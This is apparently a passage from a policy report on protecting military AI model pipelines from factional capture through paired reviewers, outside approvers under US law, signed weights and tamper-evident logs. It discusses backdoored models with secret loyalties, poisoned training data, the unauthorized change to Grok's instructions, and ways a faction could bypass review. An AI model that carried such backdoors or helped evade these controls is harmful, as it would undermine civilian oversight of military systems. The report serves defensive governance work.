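| Command | Field commanders make many decisions, under one clear chain | Leaders centralize decisions, bypass the chain and rotate officers often |
| Information | Officers share it widely | Leaders restrict contact between officers and watch for plots |

Talmadge thought that rulers who fear coups more often discourage military expertise than encourage it, because officers who win battles can also organize conspiracies, and a live-fire exercise gives them an excuse to move troops. Talmadge's examples were Saddam Hussein's Iraq for much of his rule and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941. Earlier scholars had argued that rulers encourage expertise because skilled officers understand how risky a coup is.

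Her book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, and finds that these practices help explain why some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly. Two pairs of countries cannot rule out other causes, but Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) reached a similar conclusion statistically in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*. The more a country protected itself against coups relative to its opponent, the worse it did on the battlefield. They attributed this to weaker leadership and initiative and to poor coordination between units. Rulers seem to know about the loss, since Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that they look for other ways to compensate.

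Model review can avoid much of this harm. A ministry can bring in an outside reviewer without promoting incompetent engineers or banning tests. In theory, a ruler could likewise build a separate guard and let the army train freely, but Talmadge argues that rulers in serious danger seldom trust the guard to defeat a capable army, so they weaken the army as well.

Hiding reviewers' identities and verdicts from each other resembles the restrictions on contact between officers. If a reviewer finds poisoned data in one project and cannot tell colleagues on another, those colleagues may let the same data through. The ministry should therefore restrict discussion only while a case is open and circulate technical findings as soon as both verdicts are recorded.

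### Reviewers have no troops

The best-supported benefit of counterbalancing comes from soldiers in separate forces, such as a presidential guard, who resist a coup in progress. Reviewers can only refuse a change or report it, which weakens the comparison. Their refusal stops the change only if the software enforces it, and their report helps only if somebody with power acts on it.

Political officers, the successors of the commissars, are a closer match because they watch commanders but usually have no troops of their own. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* tested their effects in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found that they were powerful tools for preventing coups but not especially effective at resisting one in progress. This is encouraging because a review system has to stop a bad change before anyone installs it. But political officers work inside the army all year and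 can report suspicious conversations. A reviewer who sees one file for two days would have much less chance to notice a plot.

The finding about why counterweights fight still suggests that an outside reviewer is more likely to resist a faction if the faction's success would hurt the reviewer's own organization. An agency that expects a bigger budget under the new leadership would be a poor choice, even if its chain of command is completely separate.

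Shared software could also undermine counterbalancing. If the army and the presidential guard run copies of the same model, one pair of colluding reviewers could disable or redirect both forces. The two forces would need models with separate training data, weights and approval systems, because separate reviewers for a single model do not fix this. Separate models would cost far more than requiring a second reviewer's signature.

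The comparison exaggerates one danger, since two agencies will not start a civil war by blocking each other's model updates. But cross-agency review could also cause resentment. Engineers who see outside reviewers as a sign of distrust may try to bypass them, and a ministry should expect more such attempts just after it introduces the rule.

### When the leader is the threat

All these measures protect whoever is in power, and a ruler may use them to gain more power. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin notes that her book covers traditional military coups in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It does not cover self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution does not give.

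In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Journal of Democracy, 2024), Sharan Grewal argues that powerful, politicized militaries are the most likely to stage coups, while weaker and more apolitical ones tend to help a president carry out a self-coup. Tunisia's army, which had long stayed out of politics, obeyed when President Kais Saied ordered it to shut down parliament in July 2021. Saied had recently given officers unusually high ranks and made a military doctor health minister. A Tunisian general told Grewal that refusing on constitutional grounds "would have been intervention into the political arena". By contrast, more politicized militaries refused to back their presidents in Guatemala in 1993 and Brazil in 2022.

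Choosing officers for personal loyalty makes this worse. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, argues that the practice makes a military less likely to resist the regime and more likely to obey orders to suppress protest at home. Reviewers chosen for their loyalty to a president would stop a back door meant for a colonel but approve one meant for the president.

A president could do this without breaking the pairing rule by requiring one reviewer from the army and one from an office that reports directly to the president for every change. This would make it harder for army officers to capture a model, since the president's office could refuse their changes. But that office could also see every change and block the army's security fixes, and the president, as commander-in-chief, could still pressure the army's reviewer.

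Grewal recommends that defence ministries have independent legal offices and that militaries be able to refer doubtful orders to judicial authorities, since he does not expect officers to judge the constitutionality of every order themselves. A reviewer faced with a change that makes a model obey the president over the law would need a similar way to refer it, without going through anyone the president can dismiss.

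## Approvers from other branches of government: the legal limits

Reviewers from the army and a civilian agency still share a superior at the top of the executive branch. In the United States, that superior is the president. Prime ministers are in a similar position, since the ministers who run different departments usually keep their jobs only while the prime minister wants them there. If the review is meant to guard against that leader, the second approval has to come from someone the leader does not control.

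### How one leader reaches separate agencies

Appointments can change an agency without any firings or confrontation. Suppose three organizations have 20 reviewers each, each loses four a year, and a new president's appointees fill every vacancy with a loyalist who stays. After one year, a randomly chosen pair from two different organizations has a 4% chance of consisting of two loyalists. The chance rises to 16% after two years and 64% after four.

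A president who needs a signature from a particular office can get it faster by dismissing whoever holds the office, and can keep replacing them until somebody signs. In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it, and the next official in line fired Cox the same evening.

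The hope of promotion can have the same effect without anyone giving an order. In peacetime, US law generally protects military officers from being dismissed from the service without a court martial, but it does not protect their current posts or entitle them to better ones. A colonel who wants to become a general needs the president's nomination, and may think about that before refusing a change the president wants.

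### A second signature on a nuclear launch

The most developed proposals for checking a president's military orders concern nuclear weapons. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. According to NTI, an organization that works to reduce nuclear threats, no statute requires the president to consult a lawyer first, and the crews who carry out the order check who gave it but not whether it is legal.

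In November 2017, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held the first congressional hearing in 41 years on the president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, said that if he doubted an order's legality, he would tell the president so and say he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know.

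In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Columbia University professors Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed requiring two certifications before any first use of nuclear weapons. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. The rule would not apply to retaliation against a nuclear attack.

Betts and Waxman (2018) developed the argument in *The President and the Bomb*. Officers have a duty to disobey a plainly illegal order, but few would trust their own reading of the law over the president's in a crisis, and a military that picks which orders to follow is itself dangerous. A missing certificate would give officers a clear legal reason to wait. It would also help stop a false order from a hacker or a rogue aide, and the delay would give the vice president and cabinet time to remove an irrational president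 under the 25th Amendment.

*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) responded that the existing system has helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. Military AI models have no comparable record, so this argument for keeping an existing system does not extend to them.

A more serious weakness is that both certifiers work for the president, who could dismiss them and ask their replacements, as Nixon did. This is the best argument for an approver outside the executive. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a president would misuse a model and could make every executive reviewer comply. If an outside approver would agree to the misuse 10% of the time, requiring their approval cuts the risk to 0.5%. If the approver is a party ally who would agree 80% of the time, the risk is still 4%.

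Some proposals would require approval from outside the cabinet. A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized nuclear weapons. A later version had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, but the Union of Concerned Scientists noted that the bill lacked the bipartisan support it needed. In 2021, House Democrats wrote to President Biden with several options. One, according to TheBlaze, would require officials in the line of succession, starting with the vice president and the speaker of the House, to agree to a launch.

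| Who must agree | Can the president dismiss them from office? | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary and attorney general | Yes | The president's power as commander-in-chief |
| Vice president and House speaker | No | The speaker is a member of Congress |
| Congress, by declaring war | No | The president's power as commander-in-chief |

### Why Congress cannot hold the second key

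The Constitution bars members of Congress from holding another federal office at the same time, and Supreme Court decisions have ruled out the obvious workarounds.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a 1985 law that had the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, work out spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the comptroller general for reasons such as neglect of duty, though it had never done so. The Court reasoned that Congress controls any official it can remove, and that it may not control how the government carries out the law. This is the common-superior argument with Congress as the superior. The ruling bars giving a veto over model changes to a reviewer whom Congress could dismiss.

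The review board in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991) resembles a model-review board even more closely. Congress had leased two airports to a regional authority on condition that nine members of Congress could veto its major decisions. The authority argued that the nine served as individuals representing airport users. The Court disagreed and held the veto unconstitutional whether the power was executive or legislative. Agents of Congress could not exercise executive power, and an exercise of legislative power had to pass both houses and be presented to the president, as the Court had required in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

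A speaker's veto over launches or model changes would probably fail for the same reasons. The Markey–Lieu bill avoids this problem because Congress would act as a whole, using its power to declare war.

### The commander-in-chief argument

Opponents of launch checks argue that because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, Congress cannot decide who must agree to a military order. Betts and Waxman answered that Congress has the power to declare war and regulate the military, and that certification does not take away any military option. They doubted that courts would ever settle the question, but noted that presidents often follow such laws without conceding that they must, for example by reporting troop deployments to Congress under the War Powers Resolution of 1973.

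The commander-in-chief argument seems weaker against rules for changing AI models. Congress already decides which weapons the armed forces can buy, and reviewing training data months before deployment looks more like buying a weapon than directing a battle. The argument would be stronger against a rule that stopped a commander from giving a model new tasks during a war. A law requiring outside approval would be easier to defend legally if it covered only lasting changes, such as changes to whose orders a model follows.

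### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress could also try to create a reviewer inside the executive branch whom the president cannot easily dismiss, but the U.S. Supreme Court made this much harder in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection and competition regulator, without giving any of the reasons the law required. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to restrict such dismissals.

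The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must be removable at will. It quoted James Madison, who said that even the lowest officers should depend on the president through a "chain of dependence". That chain makes approval by two executive agencies weak, because both answer to the same president. The majority also noted that most early state governors could act only with a council's consent, and that the framers rejected this model because they thought it hid faults and blurred responsibility. Opponents of a mandatory second signature could make the same argument.

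The decision even casts doubt on using an approver from another branch. In the 1790s, the chief justice and the vice president sat on a commission that managed the national debt. The U.S. Supreme Court said that the president could not have removed either from their main office but could have removed them from the commission. If Congress named a judge or vice president to review military AI models, the president could apparently remove that person from the reviewing role.

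The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that, on the same day as the ruling, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history. It adds that the Court did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head or another senior official. The head of a military model-review agency would almost certainly be removable at will, but the engineers who do the reviews might not be.

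### Dismissals in 2025 and the rulings that followed

Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside their own departments. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 of them without giving either. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Senators asked for the missing notice, but CBS News reported that months later they had received no response.

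Eight of the inspectors general sued, including the one for the Defense Department. Government Executive (2025) reported that the judge called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. Even if she had reinstated them, the president could have sent the notice and removed them again 30 days later. The case was still open in July 2026.

In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders. Federal law already forbade Defense Department officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but that did not protect their jobs. The independent legal offices that Grewal recommends for defence ministries would therefore need stronger protection. Executive Functions, a newsletter on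 presidential power, has since expressed serious doubt that subordinates would now refuse an illegal nuclear order.

Lower-ranking officials have had more success in court. The Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, in July 2025 without giving a cause. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the firing broke civil-service law, and that Congress may generally limit the removal of inferior officers. One precedent for that principle is an 1886 case in which the Supreme Court sided with a Navy cadet engineer whom the navy secretary had discharged in peacetime, contrary to statute.

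Other cases could still have the opposite outcome. In March 2026, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, accepted the government's argument that the attorney general can fire immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction. Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026) reports that a full appeals court agreed to review that decision. In December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that another such challenge could proceed. The board is also exposed to presidential pressure. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to review the firing of one of the board's members, according to Law360.

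A dismissed reviewer who sues may also win too late. Comey waited 15 months for a ruling, while a faction might need a reviewer gone for only a day. The approval software should therefore keep a dismissed reviewer's refusal in force and freeze any change that reviewer had not finished assessing. A president could then still dismiss the reviewer, but would gain much less from it.

### Forms of outside control that may survive

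**Voting rules.** The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to approve a dangerous model change, and no party may hold more than three seats. If the president fires the two opposition members, the remaining three can't approve the change until the Senate confirms somebody from outside the president's party. That person could still be a loyalist, so the rule works best when the Senate is willing to reject one. A court might also see the rule as interfering with the president's military powers.

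The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. A military model could go without important fixes for just as long if the body that had to approve them lacked a quorum.

**Notice to Congress.** A law could require the military to notify Congress of a change and then wait, say, 30 days before installing it. This is probably the safest option legally, because Congress could block the change only by passing a new law. But the requirement is easy to get around. Presidents must give Congress advance notice of major arms sales, but in 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the wait for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both houses voted to block the sales, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. Notice may still deter a leader who depends on secrecy.

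**Conditions on funding.** Congress can refuse to pay for any model that lacks the required approvals. After receiving notice of a change, Congress has to act to stop it, but a model's funding runs out unless Congress renews it. The executive can still ignore the condition. In 2014, the Obama administration exchanged five Guantanamo detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress 30 days' notice, which was a condition of funding such transfers. Congress's audit office concluded that the Defense Department had broken the law, but only after the exchange.

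**Court warrants.** Federal judges are among the few officials whom neither the president nor a simple majority in Congress can remove. A special court already approves some national-security surveillance in secret. But judges decide legal questions, and a dispute over the quality of training data may not be one. A warrant would better suit a change that lets a military model search Americans' private messages. The surveillance court usually hears only the government's side and has approved nearly every application, so a court that reviews AI models would need its own technical experts to argue against doubtful changes.

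### Parliamentary approval in Germany

In 1994, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send troops on armed missions abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government's request must set out the mission, its area, the maximum number of troops, its duration and its cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it. Requests for small missions pass automatically unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members ask for a full debate within seven days. In an emergency the government may act first, but must withdraw the troops if the Bundestag then refuses consent.

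Members of the Bundestag can therefore veto military deployments, whereas the US Supreme Court would not let nine members of Congress veto airport decisions. But they are less independent of the chancellor than this power suggests, because the chancellor normally leads the majority. In 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to fight terrorism after the September 11 attacks with a vote of confidence in his government, and won with two votes to spare. The Bundestag seems never to have refused a government's request to send troops, but the need for its consent may still deter governments from proposing missions they expect it to reject.

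Germany's procedure for parliamentary approval could be adapted to military software, although German law does not require a vote on it. A parliament could approve a mandate for each model, specifying its purpose, the systems it may control, whose orders it follows and when permission expires. Ordinary reviewers would then check each update against the mandate, and only an update that went beyond it would need another vote.

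### Secrecy, speed, competence and partisan blocking

Outside approval means more people know about a secret model. Covert operations raise a similar problem, and in extraordinary cases the president can limit notice of them to eight congressional leaders from both parties. Those leaders would struggle to assess a back door themselves, so they would need a small technical staff with security clearances. The added risk of a leak seems worth accepting for changes to a model's loyalties, but not for every routine update.

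Delay matters most when missiles are already in the air. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, counted a fast response to such an attack among the virtues of leaving launch decisions to the president alone. Few model changes are that urgent, and engineers can undo them, unlike a missile launch. The military could return to the last approved version without outside approval. It could also install an urgent fix first and remove it if the outside approver refused. Fixes that affect whose orders the model follows would still need approval before installation, because a faction might need a back door for only a few hours.

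Most legislators and judges cannot evaluate training data. Betts and Waxman dealt with this by giving each official one question they were competent to answer. An outside approver of model changes could likewise decide only whether a change stays within the law and the model's mandate. Congress's audit office could test the model and report its findings during the waiting period. Under *Bowsher*, that office cannot approve the change, but in *Slaughter* the Court again distinguished executive power from gathering information for Congress.

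Partisan blocking is the hardest problem. For most of 2023, Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 military promotions to protest the Defense Department's abortion policy, which was unrelated to the officers' merits. An opposition politician with a veto over model changes could hold up security fixes in the same way. Requiring checkable reasons for a refusal, as suggested earlier, would help. Congress could also let routine changes proceed without approval after a deadline. Changes to whose orders a model follows should always require approval, even though a partisan opponent could then block a good one, because the existing version can usually stay in service during the dispute.

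## Applying pairing rules to a military model pipeline, and their cost

The courts have left the US Congress little room to place an outside approver over military models, so most reviewers will have to come from the executive branch. The Defense Department already requires several senior officials to approve some weapons, and AI companies require two people for some actions on their models. Neither arrangement was designed to stop a faction, but a pairing rule could borrow from both.

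### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs three approvals again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

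The review requires approval from three officials in separate offices, but all three answer to the defense secretary. If there is an urgent military need, any of them can ask the deputy secretary to waive the whole review. A faction that included the deputy secretary and one approver could therefore bypass the other two. A federal law summarized by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the department to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, explaining the reasons for it and its expected length. That makes a secret waiver riskier, though the weapon could be in use for a month before anyone in Congress hears of it.

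The approvers mainly verify that commanders can exercise judgment over the use of force, that testing is realistic, and that the design keeps failures rare. The directive lists enemy infiltration of the supply chain as a possible cause of failure and requires protection against tampering. But an approver could do the whole job conscientiously without asking whether the people who trained the model were honest.

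Many military models never reach these officials. The directive applies only to weapons, so the army model from the first section, which summarizes intelligence and drafts supply plans, would need none of the three signatures. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt from the senior review, and so are some supervised defences against incoming attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that could operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Anduril's Altius drone can recognize and track targets by itself, but its operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. Removing that step might take only a small change to the software. The change would require a senior review, but somebody would first have to notice and report it.

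The same difficulty arises when engineers retrain a model in a weapon that has already passed review. The weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, targets or conditions change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A back door would not by itself trigger a new review, because nobody would list it among the changes.

All of this comes from the 2023 text, which may have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or brought weapons into service faster.

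### Thirty days to deploy

In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy that aims to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", and it lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. Managers of the main projects report their deployment speed every month. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

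The board could waive any pairing rule that the department created through its own policy, so the rule would need to be in a statute. Congress may do something similar for autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would write the existing weapons review into law. It would also give new duties to the department's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

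A reorganization can weaken a pairing rule even if no one waives it. Until August 2025, the department's chief digital and AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes a memo that moved the officer under the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board and approves autonomous weapons before development. A reviewer from the AI office and one from the research office would now share a superior whose duties include clearing obstacles to deployment.

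Drone reviewers could soon be in a similar position. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a plan to put the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, which should begin operating by October 2027. The two officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth. If an army reviewer and a navy reviewer both moved to the new command, they would share a commander but still satisfy a rule requiring "two services" on paper. A pairing rule should therefore specify who may command the reviewers, and somebody should recheck who commands them after every reorganization.

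Some newer policies provide useful foundations. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval, but it does not specify who in the government must approve or how many people must agree. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September, requires the department's components to protect their automated software pipelines as critical infrastructure. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a human must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety, though one person from the developer's own team might satisfy that requirement. Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, which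 would help a reviewer trace a bad change.

### Two people at the same company

AI companies have come closer to a two-person rule for models. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that access to model weights needed authorization from two people. OpenAI has described multi-party approval for access to the weights of its research models. Google also applies the idea to code changes through Binary Authorization for Borg, a system that checks that a second engineer has reviewed code before it runs on production servers. Engineers can bypass the check in an emergency, but doing so leaves a record for others to audit.

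These controls work best against a lone thief or a careless engineer. The second person is normally a colleague, and both answer to the same chief executive, whom Forethought considers the most likely source of a secret loyalty. Anthropic also explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its May 2025 standard had to withstand.

A simpler incident began that month, on May 14, when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This person had bypassed xAI's review process for such changes. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and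 have staff monitor its answers at all hours.

Better pairing would not have stopped the change to Grok's instructions, because no second person reviewed it. A short instruction was enough to alter Grok's answers to many people, so nobody had to poison its training data. Users noticed quickly because the replies were so strange, but they would have been much slower to notice a model that drafted slightly worse supply plans for one division. Two months after the change, the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

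A military pairing rule needs software that can block a change nobody else has reviewed, and companies such as Google are ahead of the department here. The rule also needs access to reviewers whose superiors are in different parts of government, which the department has and the companies lack.

Forethought recommends several measures that would support pairing rules in a military model pipeline. AI developers should have multiple independent groups attack their models to find weaknesses, and should audit for secret loyalties by examining the models, the training data and the training code. Their security should hold even against their own senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from several providers, build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature, and ensure that no one person directs enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

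The summary of these recommendations doesn't cover which individuals should review a change together. Independence between groups isn't enough to determine this. Two outside teams may both hope for another contract from the developer, and so have the same incentive as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories used to hire. Two suppliers may train on the same poisoned web pages. NSPM-11 also calls for models from multiple vendors and for standard testing methods, but it doesn't specify who should sign off on a change. It orders agencies to set up joint exchanges of data and models, so one bad approval could spread to several agencies.

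### One retraining request

An army engineer wants to retrain the supply-planning model on 6,000 reports from a recent exercise, because it keeps misreading the names of new units. The design below combines measures from earlier sections. No military is known to use all of them together.

On Monday morning the engineer submits the request, and software enters it in a log. The entry includes the purpose of the change and a cryptographic hash of the reports, the training code and the current weights. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different hash. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to recompute all the later ones. An office outside the Defense Department keeps its own copy of the log, which would expose the alteration.

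The log prevents the engineer from swapping the data after approval or quietly withdrawing the request after drawing unwelcome reviewers. It cannot reveal poison that was already in the reports. It also cannot catch a change that nobody enters in it, which is how customs staff in Madagascar got around their outside lottery. The army's computers therefore load only weights with digital signatures from two reviewers. Whoever controls the signing software could still bypass the system, so changes to that software need the same two approvals.

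At noon the outside office draws one reviewer from a list of ten in the army and one from a list of ten in the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which gives 100 possible pairs, numbered 00 to 99. To make the draw, the army and the outside office each choose a long secret number at random and publish its hash. They then reveal the numbers and add them, and the last two digits of the total determine which pair gets the request. For example, numbers ending in 57 and 68 select pair 25. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, because the new number would not match the published hash. The side that reveals second could work out the result first and refuse to reveal its number, so a refusal has to trigger an investigation.

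The draw prevents the engineer and the engineer's commander from choosing the reviewers. But someone in the outside office could leak the names, and a patient faction could try to win over everyone on such a short list.

The chosen reviewers have no common superior below the president, which guards against pressure from a general or a defense secretary. An army officer and a National Security Agency (NSA) analyst would not qualify, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and both answer to the defense secretary. Pairing reviewers from two cabinet departments is better, though it doesn't protect against the president or a faction with members in both. The reviewers also need separately managed computers, or one contractor could produce both signatures.

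Each reviewer examines the reports and the code alone, then tests the retrained weights on an isolated machine. The software hides each verdict until both are in, so a colonel can't talk a laboratory scientist into approving. The scientist finds that 300 of the reports come from a source not on the approved list, and refuses approval. The army reviewer, who checked a different sample, approved.

The refusal and its reason go into the log, and a corrected request returns to the same scientist, so resubmitting it cannot produce a friendlier pair. If the engineer thinks the refusal is groundless, a technical panel from outside both departments decides whether the reason is valid. However, the scientist is now an obvious target for pressure, and an engineer with bad intentions could later try to include the 300 reports in another change. The outside office should therefore search each new request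 for data that a reviewer has already refused.

Both reviewers serve for at most three years, leave at different times, and then move to posts of similar standing. This limits how much they can trade favours but does not stop reviewers who collude out of conviction. If reviewers take six months to learn the job, about a sixth of them would still be learning at any time and more likely to miss something.

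If the army were at war and fuel were going to the wrong units because of the misread names, waiting for both reviewers might be unacceptable. Returning to the last approved version would not help, because that version has the fault. The emergency path lets one duty reviewer from the Energy laboratories approve the new weights at any hour. The new weights run only for the affected units and expire after three days unless the two reviewers from the lottery also sign.

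A faction could find out who is on duty, so the emergency path never covers changes to whose orders a model follows or which weapons it controls. Someone also has to count how often engineers use the path. If real emergencies average 0.8 a week and occur independently, there should be four or more in fewer than 1% of weeks. Several such weeks in peacetime would suggest that engineers are using the path for convenience. War would produce clusters of real emergencies, making abuse harder to spot when it would be most dangerous.

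### Staff and delay

If the pipeline handles 40 changes a week and each needs two three-hour reviews, the reviews take 240 hours a week. Sixteen reviewers who each gave 15 hours a week would be too few, because they would provide exactly 240 hours and have no spare time to clear the backlog after one of them fell ill or a week brought 45 changes. The 20 reviewers in the example would provide 300 hours, so the work would take up 80% of their reviewing time.

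Twenty people working 15 hours a week equals 7.5 full-time staff. Even at $250,000 each, they would cost under $2 million a year, which is trivial for a large military programme. Finding the people would be much harder. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the department's division for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Congress's audit office found that the shortage had hindered the division's work, and that 29 of 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. The related working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

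Security clearances slow recruitment further. In recent years, a US Top Secret clearance has taken roughly eight months on average. With 20 reviewers on three-year terms, the pool needs almost seven new people a year, so four or five candidates would be waiting for a clearance at any time. NSPM-11 orders work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government, who might fill some gaps. Many of them would presumably work for the companies whose models need review, and the rule would have to bar them from reviewing their employers' products.

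The Energy Department might also be reluctant. Its laboratories supply half the review hours for a model it doesn't use, and it would probably prefer to keep its best people on its own projects. Congress could pay the laboratories directly for the reviewers' time, so that the army cannot cut the funding if they refuse to approve a model.

AI coding tools could raise reviewers' workload. At a navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, developers reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. If developers left that filtering to the formal reviewers, 40 acceptable changes would require about 133 submissions and 800 hours of review. Engineers should be required to test their changes before submitting them, and the log should record whose submissions regularly fail.

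The delay depends on the slower reviewer. Suppose each review takes one day on average, including time in a queue, and the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are quick but a few drag on. With two reviewers working at once, the first finishes after half a day on average. Under this distribution, the time a review has already taken doesn't affect how much longer it should take, so the second reviewer still needs another day on average, for a total of 1.5 days. A third reviewer raises the total to 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 1.83 days.

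| Reviewers | Average wait | Chance of waiting more than three days |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 day | 5% |
| Two at the same time | 1.5 days | 10% |
| Three at the same time | 1.83 days | 14% |
| Two, one after the other | 2 days | 20% |

The assumption of independent times is optimistic, since a holiday or a network failure could hold up both reviewers.

An extra half-day fits easily into a 30-day deadline for deploying a new commercial model. The review itself would take much longer than a day, and the deadline leaves perhaps two or three weeks for it. If the vendor does not share its training data, the reviewers can only test the finished weights, and such audits have a poor record of finding narrow secret loyalties. For a model that will control weapons, it would be safer to keep using the previous one until both reviewers are satisfied, even if that means missing the deadline.

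War could overwhelm the system. If there were five times as many changes, review would take 1,200 hours a week, or 100 reviewers at the same workload. No ministry could clear and train another 80 specialists in the first month of a war. The ministry would have to decide beforehand which reviews to drop, because a commander who decides during the fighting will be tempted to drop them all.

### What happened to the NSA's rule

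The NSA adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists a huge collection of secret files in 2013. Within weeks, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it would introduce the rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators. That August, he said the agency planned to eliminate about 90% of them by automating their work.

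Automating a military model pipeline leaves fewer people who could steal files, but also fewer who might notice a theft or refuse to help.

Three years later, the Defense Department's inspector general reported on a sample of the NSA's reforms. The agency had introduced two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms, but it did not consistently lock the server racks inside them. It also had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. The NSA was wealthy, security-minded and had just suffered a disastrous leak, so a ministry without such a scandal should expect to do worse. The audit can't show whether the rule prevented any thefts, and the NSA does not seem to have explained publicly how it chose the second person.

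A ministry can learn more from that inspection than from Alexander's promise. Inspectors could quickly find out whether a pairing rule still works by trying to load an unsigned file or asking to swap reviewers after the random draw. They should report to someone other than the officials who run the pipeline.

### The case for lighter rules

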